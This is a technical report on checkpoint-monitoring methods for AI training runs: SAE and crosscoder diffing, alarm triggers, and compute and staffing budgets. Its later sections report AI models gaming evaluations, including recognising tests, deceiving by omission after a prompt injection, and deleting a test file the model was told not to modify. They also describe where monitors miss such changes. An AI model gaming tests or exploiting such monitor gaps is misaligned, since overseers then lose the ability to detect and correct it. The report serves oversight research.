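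Another failure matters more for a chain of updates. In a design that learns an activation threshold for each feature, the 8-bit optimizer state rounded away most of the small adjustments to the thresholds. The SAE had 70 active features per token, compared with 17 at full precision, and the training loss did not reveal the problem. Warm-started updates also consist of small adjustments, so similar errors could build up from one checkpoint to the next. Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds at full precision largely fixed the problem in a short test with one random seed.

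## Comparing checkpoints only when a cheaper signal changes

A developer can reduce the number of comparisons instead of the compute each one takes. They calculate a metric that needs little compute at every checkpoint and run a full comparison, such as fitting a crosscoder, only when that metric changes. This saves a lot of compute if most checkpoints contain nothing of interest, but it works only if the metric responds to the changes the developer cares about.

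### Triggers and their errors

A trigger is a rule that starts a comparison when a signal passes a set threshold. A false alarm is an alarm at a checkpoint where nothing important has changed, and a miss is an important change that raises no alarm. The detection delay is the number of training steps between the change and the alarm.

Developers already use live triggers to catch instability in large training runs. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an open language model, describes monitoring the loss with a z-score, which measures how far the current value is from recent ones relative to their variation. The monitor caught a severe spike near step 464,000 immediately, and the developers rolled training back only when a spike passed a preset threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts a spike wherever the z-score exceeds 5. If the noise followed a normal distribution, a z-score that high would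 occur by chance about once in 3.5 million steps (own calculation). *ZClip* (2025) uses a z-score to detect unusually large gradients and shrinks them automatically. None of these triggers starts a comparison of internal features.

A rule for sudden spikes is poorly suited to gradual change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

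Here z_t is the deviation from a fixed baseline and k is an allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to S_t per checkpoint on average and raises an alarm after about ten checkpoints. An alarm triggered by a single value above 5 would go off at only about one checkpoint in 30,000 after the same shift (own calculation). *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM to find when a model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, though it worked from saved checkpoints.

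### Candidate signals and what they cost

| Signal | Extra compute per checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | None, because training already records it | Averages over all text |
| Task scores | Running a test set, plus writing and grading any open-ended answers | Covers only the tested skills |
| Similarity of activations to an earlier checkpoint | A forward pass over a probe set | Also responds to harmless learning |
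| Reconstruction error of a frozen dictionary | The same pass, plus 4dF FLOPs per token | Rises as the model drifts |
| Drift along chosen directions | The same pass, plus one dot product per direction | Covers only known concerns |
| Effective rank of the activations | The same pass, plus one matrix decomposition | Describes only the overall spread |

The last four signals can share one forward pass, so a developer who computes one can add the others for little extra compute. A pass that runs 115 prompts of 50 tokens each through half of a model takes only as much compute as training on about 1,000 tokens (own calculation).

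Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. If p_i is the share of their variance along the ith main direction, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and 100 when it is spread evenly over 100. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia. It fell during the first steps, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the loss declined almost steadily. Effective rank therefore provides information that the loss does not. But it went through only three broad phases in a whole run, so it would prompt only a few comparisons.

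### Choosing checkpoints with the whole run in view

*Crosscoding Through Time* shows how signals that take little compute can guide comparisons that take more. Before training any crosscoder, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut plotted each model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of its middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, averaged over the test sentences. They then chose four checkpoints per model.

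| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints | What the signals showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% by 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing |
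| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped at 6 billion tokens, unevenly across languages, and levelled off after 55 billion |

At the paper's estimate of 6 A100-hours per pair, comparing all 153 consecutive pairs of Pythia-1B's public checkpoints would take 918 hours, or about 23% of the training run's compute. The selected comparisons in the paper take 30 hours with one random seed (own calculations).

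However, Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after training, when they could see the whole run, so they did not test a live trigger. A developer watching OLMo-1B at 33 billion tokens couldn't have known that accuracy was about to level off for the remaining 99% of the run. They also set no numerical threshold, so they have no rate of misses or false alarms, and they acknowledge that their conclusions can depend on the choice of checkpoints.

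They also included each model's final checkpoint, whatever the signals showed. This mattered for Pythia-1B, where the crosscoder found features that affected grammar at 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. Accuracy was the same at both checkpoints, so an accuracy trigger would not have prompted the comparison.

### How false alarms reduce the saving

Let K be the number of checkpoints, c_t the cost of checking the trigger once and c_d the cost of one comparison. If a share a of checkpoints raises an alarm, true or false, triggered diffing costs

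$$K c_t + a K c_d$$

Scheduled diffing at all K checkpoints takes K·c_d compute. Triggered diffing takes c_t/c_d + a times as much, so when the trigger takes very little compute relative to a diff, the alarm rate a determines nearly all of the total.

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints and each comparison takes 12 GPU-hours, the paper's estimate for a three-checkpoint crosscoder. Comparing at every checkpoint takes 12,000 GPU-hours, about three times as much as training Pythia-1B. Now suppose checking the trigger takes 3 minutes, ten checkpoints contain an important change, and the trigger catches eight of them. The table shows the effect of false alarms at the other 990 (own calculations).

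| False alarms at unchanged checkpoints | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are false | GPU-hours | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 55% | 265 | 45 |
| 5% | 58 | 86% | 740 | 16 |
| 20% | 206 | 96% | 2,522 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 503 | 98% | 6,086 | 2.0 |

Important changes are rare in this example, so even a 1% false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. Someone also has to spend time examining the result of each alarm, and the GPU-hours don't include that time.

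These factors overstate the benefit because comparing at every checkpoint isn't necessary. The 265 GPU-hours in the first row are also enough for 22 scheduled comparisons, one every 45 checkpoints. Comparing checkpoint 45 with checkpoint 90 can reveal any lasting change between them, so the sparse schedule could find all ten changes, with an average delay of about 22 checkpoints. The trigger finds eight almost immediately. If each comparison uses the last compared checkpoint as its reference, the trigger may find the other two at the next alarm, even a false one, but there is no guarantee of when that alarm will come. The main benefit of a trigger is therefore that it finds changes sooner and dates them more precisely.

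Triggers also help less when the comparison takes little compute. Updating a warm-started dictionary for one early layer of Pythia-410M at 1,000 checkpoints would take about 1.2% of the training run's compute (own calculation), so a developer might as well update it every time. Triggers are better suited to crosscoders, dictionaries at every layer and anything that requires human review.

### Error rates in practice

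Few studies report misses, false alarms and warning time together. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report all three for grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones. They trained small transformers on modular addition and repeatedly recorded the probability the model gave the correct answer on each of 100 fixed examples. They then fitted a linear model to how the distribution of these probabilities changed over a short window. Their alarm goes off when the fit becomes much worse than its baseline for that run.

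| Alarm rule | Caught, of 5 runs that grokked | False alarms, of 12 that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times the baseline | 5 | 11 |
| Error above 10 times the baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 | 6 |
| Error above 20 times the baseline | 2 | 3 |

The rule that required two windows gave a median warning of 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. On another set of random seeds, the same rule detected nothing. Yet the underlying signal had an AUROC of about 0.93, so a signal can rank runs well without providing a threshold that works on the next run.

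These rates are also per run. A trigger with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint will almost certainly raise at least one over 1,000 checkpoints.

Nghiem and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the threshold in their alarm for emergent misalignment, which they tested on fine-tuning runs of 626 steps. The alarm combined the step number with the size of the drift along the main direction of change in trait space. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and flagged at most 2.8% of the checkpoints in benign runs. But at 0.4, it flagged 25% of the benign checkpoints for the Qwen model, and at 0.6, it missed 26% of the dangerous ones for Llama. A threshold chosen for one model could easily be a bad choice for another.

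They propose using their monitor to decide when to run the full behavioural evaluation with graded answers. On the 468 test checkpoints described earlier, their best monitor raised 213 correct alarms and five false ones. Evaluating just the flagged checkpoints would have avoided only about half of the evaluations (own calculation), because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. In a mostly healthy run, the same monitor would avoid a much larger share.

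Some signals appear before the change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language until they learned to continue repeated sequences (induction). A loss threshold chosen with hindsight gave a median warning of 50 steps. The formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, an internal precursor of induction, gave 975 steps, about 15% of training.

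The precursor was less reliable in a second language, where looking at the previous token was useful on its own. There it raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction from forming. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed all ten false alarms. With the appropriate rule for each language, there were no false alarms in the 33 blocked runs across both languages, but the true rate could still be up to about 9% per run (own calculation). Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a developer with a single large run has no blocked runs for comparison.

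An early warning can be a problem for triggered diffing, because a comparison made before the change will find nothing. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, in the slowest setting on one small task, a measure of the loss surface spiked after 2.6% of the training time. A developer with such a signal would have to keep making comparisons or wait for another signal.

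Measuring the delay requires dating the change, which may be hard. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the model that graded answers, then dated when the trained model began to exploit the bias. They required two signals to pass their thresholds together: the extra reward from the bias and the share of high-scoring answers that exploited it. Across 12 pairs of thresholds, the onset in one run ranged from step 301 to step 443. They could measure the extra reward only because they had introduced the bias.

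### Whether important changes move the cheap signal

The case for triggers depends on five premises:

- Important changes are rare enough that most comparisons would find nothing.
- Checking the signal takes much less compute than a comparison.
- Ordinary learning usually leaves the signal below the threshold.
- The comparison after an alarm finds the change.
- Important changes push the signal past the threshold.

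The premise about compute holds for every signal in the earlier table, except perhaps lengthy task evaluations. Whether important changes are rare depends on which changes count as important. Features keep forming throughout pretraining, so a developer who wants to know about each one needs regular comparisons. If ordinary learning sets off the trigger too often, the developer will notice during the run and can adjust the threshold. The comparison can also miss changes, because a small crosscoder may have no entry for a rare feature. If the trigger catches 80% of important changes and the comparison finds 70% of those, the developer learns of 56%.

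The premise that important changes move the signal is the weakest, because a trigger provides no evidence of the changes it misses. In OLMo-1B, the premise fails for accuracy, which mostly levelled off while the activations kept changing. A trigger based on activation similarity could have detected those changes, depending on its reference checkpoint. If each checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the one before, a trigger that compared neighbours with a threshold of 0.95 would never fire. Similarity to a fixed reference would drop below 0.95 after eight checkpoints if all the activations kept turning in the same direction, or after 52 if each turn were in a new random direction (own calculations).

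Loss can hide changes, as accuracy can. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden improvements happen throughout training but at different times for different examples, so the average stays smooth. They look for groups of examples whose loss changes at the same time, and also split each example's loss into the contributions of different directions of weight change. In a model trained on addition, the loss curves of individual examples revealed the digit positions, but only the curves split by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. The method selects its directions using the final checkpoint, so it can't trigger comparisons during training without modification.

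The average loss can hide a large improvement on a small share of tokens. If the loss falls by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average falls by 0.0002. In a batch of 2 million tokens whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 3, random sampling moves the average by about 0.002, ten times as much (own calculation). Recording the loss separately for code, chemistry and other categories would help detect changes in areas already known to be of concern, and would take little compute.

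An accuracy trigger and a similarity trigger can both miss a change that involves a rare feature. Suppose the model learns to behave differently after a particular phrase, and the feature involved is active on one token in 100,000. The grammar test doesn't contain the phrase, so accuracy stays the same. In a probe set of a million tokens, the feature is active on ten. Even if the similarity on each of them falls from 1 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.000005, while ordinary drift of 0.001 per checkpoint is 200 times as large (own calculation).

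Signals that summarize activations can also give too much weight to the directions with the most variance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on a science test barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only the 50 largest, it fell to 0.318. Much of the information needed for the test was therefore in directions with less variance, where a change would have less effect on a summary such as average similarity.

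In the example of the rare phrase, the developer could do better by looking at the ten tokens whose activations changed most. This works only if ordinary training rarely changes individual tokens' activations as much, and if the probe set contains the phrase. For a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens, there is about a 90% chance that a million-token probe set doesn't contain it. The 400 million tokens used to fit a crosscoder would contain about 40 examples (own calculations), so the full comparison might find a feature that the trigger can't detect.

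### Repairing a miss from saved checkpoints

One reply is that a miss does little harm if the developer keeps the checkpoints, because anyone who later suspects a problem can collect activations from the old weights and make the comparison then. The reply is strong when the purpose is to understand how the model developed, because keeping the weights is cheap. At 2 bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of Gemma 2 9B take up about 18 terabytes. Storing them costs about 370 dollars a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The same number of Llama 3.1 405B checkpoints takes up about 810 terabytes and costs about 16,000 dollars a month (own calculations).

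Finding out afterwards when a known feature first appeared also takes few comparisons. The developer can check the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the onset, and so on. For 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, or 120 GPU-hours instead of 12,000. This search can fail if the feature disappears after first appearing.

Returning to a checkpoint from before the change and repeating the later training costs far more. If an unwanted change occurs 30% of the way through a run and the developer discovers it at 80%, half the run must be repeated. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 13 million hours on H100 processors at 40% of their peak speed, or about $27 million at an assumed $2 per hour (own calculation). Restarting also requires the optimizer's state, which raises the storage for 1,000 checkpoints to nearly 5 petabytes, at about $97,000 a month.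 The developer could save the optimizer's state for only some checkpoints. Repair may be much cheaper if further fine-tuning can remove the unwanted behaviour.

The compute wasted by late detection gives a rough limit on how much to use for earlier detection. If a run has a 1% chance of containing a change serious enough to justify going back, reducing the delay in discovering it from 50% of the run to 5% saves an expected 0.45% of the training compute (own calculation). On these invented figures, a developer concerned only about wasted compute shouldn't use more than that on earlier detection. Preventing harm could justify using more, since a later comparison can't undo the effects of a model that people have already used.

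Retrospective diffing also needs something to prompt it. If the signal misses a change, nobody finds out until the behaviour shows up some other way or somebody compares checkpoints without an alarm.

### Adding audits to a trigger

An audit is a comparison the developer makes regardless of the trigger. Auditing a share s of checkpoints adds at most s·K·c_d to the compute used. In the example with 5% false alarms, auditing every 50th checkpoint adds 20 comparisons, or 240 GPU-hours. The total is then 980 GPU-hours, which is 92% less than comparing at every checkpoint (own calculation). Each audit should use the previous audited checkpoint as its reference, so that slow changes have time to accumulate.

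Auditing every 50th checkpoint guarantees that the developer examines any lasting change within 50 checkpoints, although the crosscoder may still fail to represent the change. If each checkpoint instead has a 2% chance of an audit, the average frequency is the same, but there is a 36% chance that no audit takes place in the first 50 checkpoints after a change. For a change that lasts only ten checkpoints, the chance of an audit in time is similar under both methods, at 20% on the fixed schedule and 18% at random (own calculations).

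Random audits are more useful when important events might follow a pattern. If the developer changes the training data every 50 checkpoints, a fixed schedule could mean always examining the model at the same point in the cycle. Random audits also make it possible to estimate how often the trigger misses a change. Suppose the developer compares each of 20 randomly chosen checkpoints that raised no alarm with the checkpoint before it, and finds no changes. The share of all such checkpoints with a missed change could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 audits, the upper limit falls to about 5% (own calculations). The estimate covers only changes that the comparison can detect.

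A sensible mixed policy would therefore combine a loose trigger, widely spaced scheduled audits and a few random ones. The developer should also compare checkpoints before any step that is hard to reverse, such as giving people access to the model, and at the end of pretraining, as Bayazit and colleagues did. To keep false alarms from triggering too many comparisons, the developer can fix the number in advance, for example by examining the checkpoint that changed most in each group of 20. This makes the workload predictable, but the developer has to wait for each group to finish, and if two important changes fell in the same group, one comparison would have to cover both. None of the studies above tested such a policy on a live training run.

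## Budgets for routine monitoring of a small, a medium and a large run

A developer can combine the methods above to monitor a whole training run. If a dictionary needs about as many tokens for a long run as for a short one, monitoring takes a large share of a small run's compute but very little of a large run's.

### Five programmes, three runs

The small, medium and large runs are those of Pythia-410M, Gemma 2 9B and Kimi K2. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token.

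| | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 302 million, without the vocabulary matrices | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 42 | 61 |
| Activation dimension d | 1,024 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

The same assumptions apply to all three runs:

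- There are 100 checkpoints, and every dictionary has an expansion factor of 16.
- Fitting a dictionary from scratch takes 1 billion tokens, and a warm-started update takes 50 million.
- Programmes that cover one layer use the middle one and stop the forward pass there.
- The frozen dictionary gets a 50-million-token update at every tenth checkpoint, which makes nine updates after the first fit. A probe set of a million tokens runs through all 100 checkpoints.
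- The triggered programme uses a probe set of the same size and raises ten alarms. After each alarm, the developer fits a crosscoder to two checkpoints on 400 million tokens, as in *Crosscoding Through Time*.
- The developer harvests activations separately from training, and each dictionary sees each token once.

The table gives the monitoring ratio R for each programme (own calculations).

| Programme | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 |
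|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries, all layers | 85% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Warm-started, all layers | 5.1% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| Warm-started, middle layer | 0.51% | 0.015% | 0.0080% |
| Frozen with refreshes, middle layer | 0.13% | 0.0039% | 0.0021% |
| Ten triggered pairs, middle layer | 0.70% | 0.021% | 0.011% |

As a check, the general formula for R gives about 1.7% for fitting new dictionaries at all layers at each of 100 checkpoints, with 1 billion tokens per checkpoint and 15 trillion training tokens. If the dictionaries are instead updated with 50 million tokens at each checkpoint after the first, it gives about 0.1%. Kimi K2's figures are slightly higher because it has 32 billion active parameters, compared with about 38 billion for the standard layout at the same depth and d, so its dictionaries are larger relative to the model.

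None of the studies above tested these token counts at the scale of the large run. For Pythia-410M, the counts are probably higher than necessary. With Xu and colleagues' token counts (300 million for the first fit and 15 million for each update), warm-started dictionaries at all layers would take 1.5% of the run's compute instead of 5.1% (own calculation).

Two of the results are counterintuitive. Triggered pairs take more compute than updating a single-layer dictionary at every checkpoint, because ten crosscoders need 8 billion harvested tokens in total, while the whole warm-started chain needs about 6 billion. The frozen programme uses less compute than the chain only if its refreshes are warm starts, because fitting a new dictionary from scratch at every tenth checkpoint would take 10 billion tokens.

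The warm-started chain also needs occasional checks for missed features. Five checks, each with two new dictionaries at every layer, would raise R for Kimi K2 from 0.11% to 0.29% (own calculation).

### How far the estimates could be wrong

Tokens, width and the number of checkpoints are all partly guesses, so the table shows how the budget for Kimi K2 changes if each is ten times as large (own calculations). For the warm-started programmes, only the updates grow, and the first fit stays at 1 billion tokens.

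| Change | New dictionaries, all layers | Warm-started, all layers | Warm-started, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0.0080% |
| Ten times the tokens per fit or update | 19% | 0.96% | 0.068% |
| Ten times the width | 17% | 1.0% | 0.023% |
| Ten times the checkpoints | 19% | 0.97% | 0.069% |
| All three | 1,700% | 85% | 1.9% |

With a single tenfold error, warm-started monitoring still takes about 1% of the run's compute or less. Three such errors at once would make monitoring every layer take too much compute, though monitoring one layer would still be feasible. Such a combination is plausible, since a wider dictionary may well need more tokens per update too.

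Errors in the other direction matter less. With 5 million tokens per update, R for all layers would drop only to 0.028%, because the first fit then accounts for two thirds of the tokens. Making the middle-layer dictionary a tenth as wide would save only 18%, because most of the compute goes to harvesting (own calculations).

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The 6ND rule doesn't cover this, because generating the responses also takes compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count three parts for each token of prompt and response:

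$$C_{\mathrm{RL}} = (2N + 2N + 6N)\,T_{\mathrm{rollout}} = 10\,N\,T_{\mathrm{rollout}}$$

Generating the response takes 2N per token, running it through a reference model takes another 2N, and the training update takes 6N. The reference model is a fixed copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. Without it, the total is 8N per token.

Reinforcement learning takes 10N FLOPs per token, compared with 6N in pretraining, so a monitor that collects activations from the same fraction of tokens uses 60% as large a share of the compute. But that fraction is usually much larger in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model the size of Kimi K2 goes through 10 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, and the developer starts with a dictionary fitted at the end of pretraining and updates it 100 times, using 50 million tokens each time. The monitor then processes half of all the reinforcement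 learning tokens (own calculations).

| Monitor during reinforcement learning | Share of its compute |
|---|---|
| Warm-started, all layers | 88% |
| Warm-started, middle layer | 6.3% |
| Warm-started, middle layer, with activations captured during generation | 1.3% |
| Frozen dictionary, middle layer, million-token probe set | 0.11% |

These shares are high, but they are shares of a stage that takes only about a thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. With a trillion tokens of reinforcement learning and the same 100 updates, the 6.3% would fall to 0.06%.

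Longer reinforcement learning may be worthwhile for other reasons. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and puzzles and looked for the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

Activations captured during generation come from the model's own text. But that text changes as the model trains, so the developer still needs a fixed set of prompts and responses to distinguish changes in the features from changes in what the model writes about.

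Speed is a harder problem. Each step in Shen and colleagues' set-up uses 256 prompts with eight responses each. At 1,000 tokens per response, producing the 50 million tokens for one update takes 24 steps (own calculation), so the dictionary describes a mixture of 24 slightly different models. That may be too slow. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their models on harmful examples, movement along their trait directions levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. A monitor that needs 24 steps of data could not have followed that change as it happened, though they used supervised fine-tuning and the speed may differ in reinforcement learning.

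A dictionary fitted before reinforcement learning may also lack the relevant features. Shen and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, training could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, and it also reinforced some wrong ones. A dictionary fitted beforehand would have had few examples of nearly absent behaviour from which to learn a feature.

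A reasonable arrangement would be to run a frozen dictionary on a small probe set every few steps and update it much less often.

### Costs that FLOPs leave out

The FLOP count assumes that every operation takes the same processor time, but processors rarely run at full speed. Training a large model typically reaches perhaps 40% of peak. Fitting dictionaries can match this. The batch time that Lieberum and colleagues reported for Gemma Scope implies that their eight processors ran at about 43% of peak (own calculation). Smaller projects did worse. The joint dictionaries described earlier took a share of processor-hours three to 20 times their share of operations. If monitoring reaches only 10% of peak, warm-started dictionaries at all layers of Kimi K2 take 0.45% of the run's processor time instead of 0.11%.

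Loading the model can take longer than running it. At 2 bytes per weight, Kimi K2 fills about 2 terabytes, so it needs at least four servers with eight 80-gigabyte processors each. At 40% of peak speed, those servers would process 50 million tokens in about four minutes. The results are also awkward to move, because one layer's activations for those tokens take up 0.7 terabytes and all 61 layers take up 44 terabytes (own calculations).

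Slowing the training run could easily waste more compute than the monitor uses. If capturing activations slows training by 1%, the lost compute is about nine times what the all-layer chain uses. Pausing to wait for results would waste even more. On 2,048 H100 processors at 40% of peak, a run like Kimi K2's would take about 43 days, and a one-hour pause at each of 100 checkpoints would add 10% to that time (own calculations). A developer should therefore let the run continue while the monitor works on a saved copy.

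Labelling the features can also cost more than fitting the dictionary. Suppose a language model writes each label for one cent, an invented price. The middle-layer dictionary for Kimi K2 has 114,688 features, so labelling them all at 100 checkpoints would cost about $115,000. The developer could instead label everything once and then relabel only the features whose activity on a fixed set of texts has changed. If 1% change between checkpoints, each later checkpoint needs 1,147 new labels and the total is about $2,300. If 10% change, the total is about $12,500 (own calculations). To catch slow changes in meaning, the developer should compare each feature's activity with its activity when it was last labelled, not with its activity at the previous checkpoint.

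Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAE outputs as complex objects that trained researchers still have to interpret carefully. If a researcher spends ten minutes on each of 20 features per checkpoint, 100 checkpoints take about 333 hours.

The next table totals these costs for the warm-started programmes on Kimi K2. The totals are this report's own calculations, based on assumed prices of $2 per processor-hour, $100 per hour of review and $300,000 for one engineer for a year. The other assumptions are that monitoring runs at 10% of peak speed and that 1% of features are relabelled at each checkpoint.

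| Cost | Middle layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $1,300 | $19,000 |
| Labels | $2,300 | $139,000 |
| Human review | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Engineering | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $337,000 | $491,000 |

At the same price per hour, processor time for the training run itself would cost about $4.2 million. The total monitoring cost is 8% of that for one layer and 12% for all layers, although monitoring compute alone is less than 0.5% in both cases. Staff account for 99% of the cost of monitoring one layer.

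Reusing a dictionary saves at most a few thousand dollars of compute, but reusing the software for ten runs would reduce the cost of monitoring one layer to about $67,000 per run, or 1.6%. The work costs too much to justify for a single small run. Training Pythia-410M would take less than $1,000 worth of H100 time, so the same staff would cost more than 400 times as much as the run (own calculations).

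### What Anthropic has done with training snapshots

Anthropic has published several accounts of using SAEs on snapshots from its own training runs, the most detailed of which is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025). Anthropic's researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a model into an assistant. They confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable on other snapshots, then used the frozen SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The comparison therefore came at the end of training.

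One feature in Anthropic's SAE is numbered 1,016,802, so the SAE must have had more than a million features, about nine times as many as the middle-layer dictionary in the Kimi K2 budget. The row with ten times the width is therefore closer to what Anthropic used. Anthropic's description of the comparison gives no figures for compute or staff time, so it can't be used to check the budgets.

The researchers ranked features by how much their average activity had changed on each of several sets of text. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, which suggested that the model had become better at recognizing tests. Feature activity had changed little on ordinary pretraining documents, and the large changes on random chat questions were mostly in features for the formatting of conversations.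 A monitor that used only pretraining documents and chat questions would have missed the main finding.

A model's responses change along with its features, so on one set of scenarios they measured activity only on the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots. An increase there couldn't come from the model writing in its response that the situation looked like a test.

To test whether the features affected the model's behavior, the researchers suppressed them. The unmodified model took no misaligned actions on 100 scenarios. Suppressing directions related to recognizing tests raised the rate to between 8% and 9% at most, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. This is much better evidence than a change in activity alone. In the earlier snapshot, however, the features only weakly predicted which individual responses would be misaligned.

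Later cards describe wider use of SAE features. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports how features changed during training. Features for deception and for recognizing evaluations did not increase substantially. A feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" rose early in post-training. A feature for blunt speech also rose, perhaps as a side effect of making the model less sycophantic. Another feature, which the researchers labelled "holding back true thoughts", was active when the model deceived by omission after a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the material it was given. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes SAE features as one of several practical tools it tried in its alignment assessment.

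The closest example of routine monitoring is from the work on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. It flagged those in which features for concepts such as reward hacking or deception were active above the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the SAE came from a single post-training snapshot, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

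Anthropic thus seems to have settled on something close to the lowest-budget programme in the table, with one layer and one dictionary for many checkpoints. All of these examples come from post-training, where a model changes much less than in pretraining, so they provide little evidence about whether a frozen dictionary would remain usable through the first half of a run like Kimi K2's.

### Whether routine monitoring is practical

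Routine monitoring is practical if the compute is affordable, the results arrive in time, the monitor detects what matters, and it provides more information for its cost than the alternatives.

Compute is the easiest part of the budget to justify. Under the assumptions above, warm-started dictionaries take about a thousandth of a large run's compute, and a tenfold error in any one assumption would raise that to about 1%. The share is not small when new dictionaries are trained at every layer of a small model, and it could also be large for short reinforcement learning runs with frequent updates. For large runs, staffing is a more serious constraint than compute.

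Whether monitoring can keep up with new checkpoints depends on the stage of training. In the Kimi K2 example, checkpoints are about ten hours apart. Updating all 61 dictionaries on 64 processors at 10% of peak speed would take about 75 minutes, and reviewing 20 features would take a little over three hours (own calculations). Both would be finished before the next checkpoint, provided that somebody is on duty. In reinforcement learning, if a step takes two minutes and checkpoints are 50 steps apart, a new checkpoint arrives every 100 minutes. The reviewer would fall behind immediately, so an automatic filter would have to discard most of the flagged features, and the developer would have to trust it.

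Detection is much harder to establish. In the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy that had changed during training, but it calls the experiments "far from airtight" and warns that they don't rule deception out. A later result supports this warning. During training, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language, and the descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none related to grading. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer more in this case and suspects that the SAE may have been too small to learn a grading feature.

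So an SAE from one of the best-resourced developers apparently lacked a feature for a safety-relevant concept that was active in a large share of the text. The researchers found the gap only by comparing the SAE with a second method, so a developer relying on the SAE alone would have missed it.

A sceptic could argue that dictionaries add little even when they work. In Sonnet 4.5, the main finding matched the model's behaviour, since the model had begun to say openly that it was being tested. The researchers reached a similar conclusion without a dictionary by exaggerating the differences between two models' next-token scores, which made such remarks more frequent. They also derived directions from pairs of short prompts, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real. In automated audits, suppressing the fictional-versus-real direction had among the strongest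 effects, as did suppressing the SAE feature for fake content. For Claude Mythos Preview, they ran the equivalent experiment with only prompt-based directions.

The comparison by Nghiem and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their seven trait directions did far better than a frozen SAE, and three of them (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to reproduce the decisions of all seven. The SAE was tiny, which made it a weak baseline, but the burden of proof is on the more complicated method. Matching features between separately fitted dictionaries is unreliable, and even good features need people to interpret them. On this view, a developer should spend the money on more behavioural tests and on better probes, which are directions or small classifiers trained to detect a known concept.

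This argument is weaker for unexpected problems, because probes depend on examples and a developer has none of a type of misbehaviour they have never seen. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the three datasets of harmful advice from their monitor's calibration data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset of reckless sports stories, the only remaining one that made all four models misaligned, it missed 68%.

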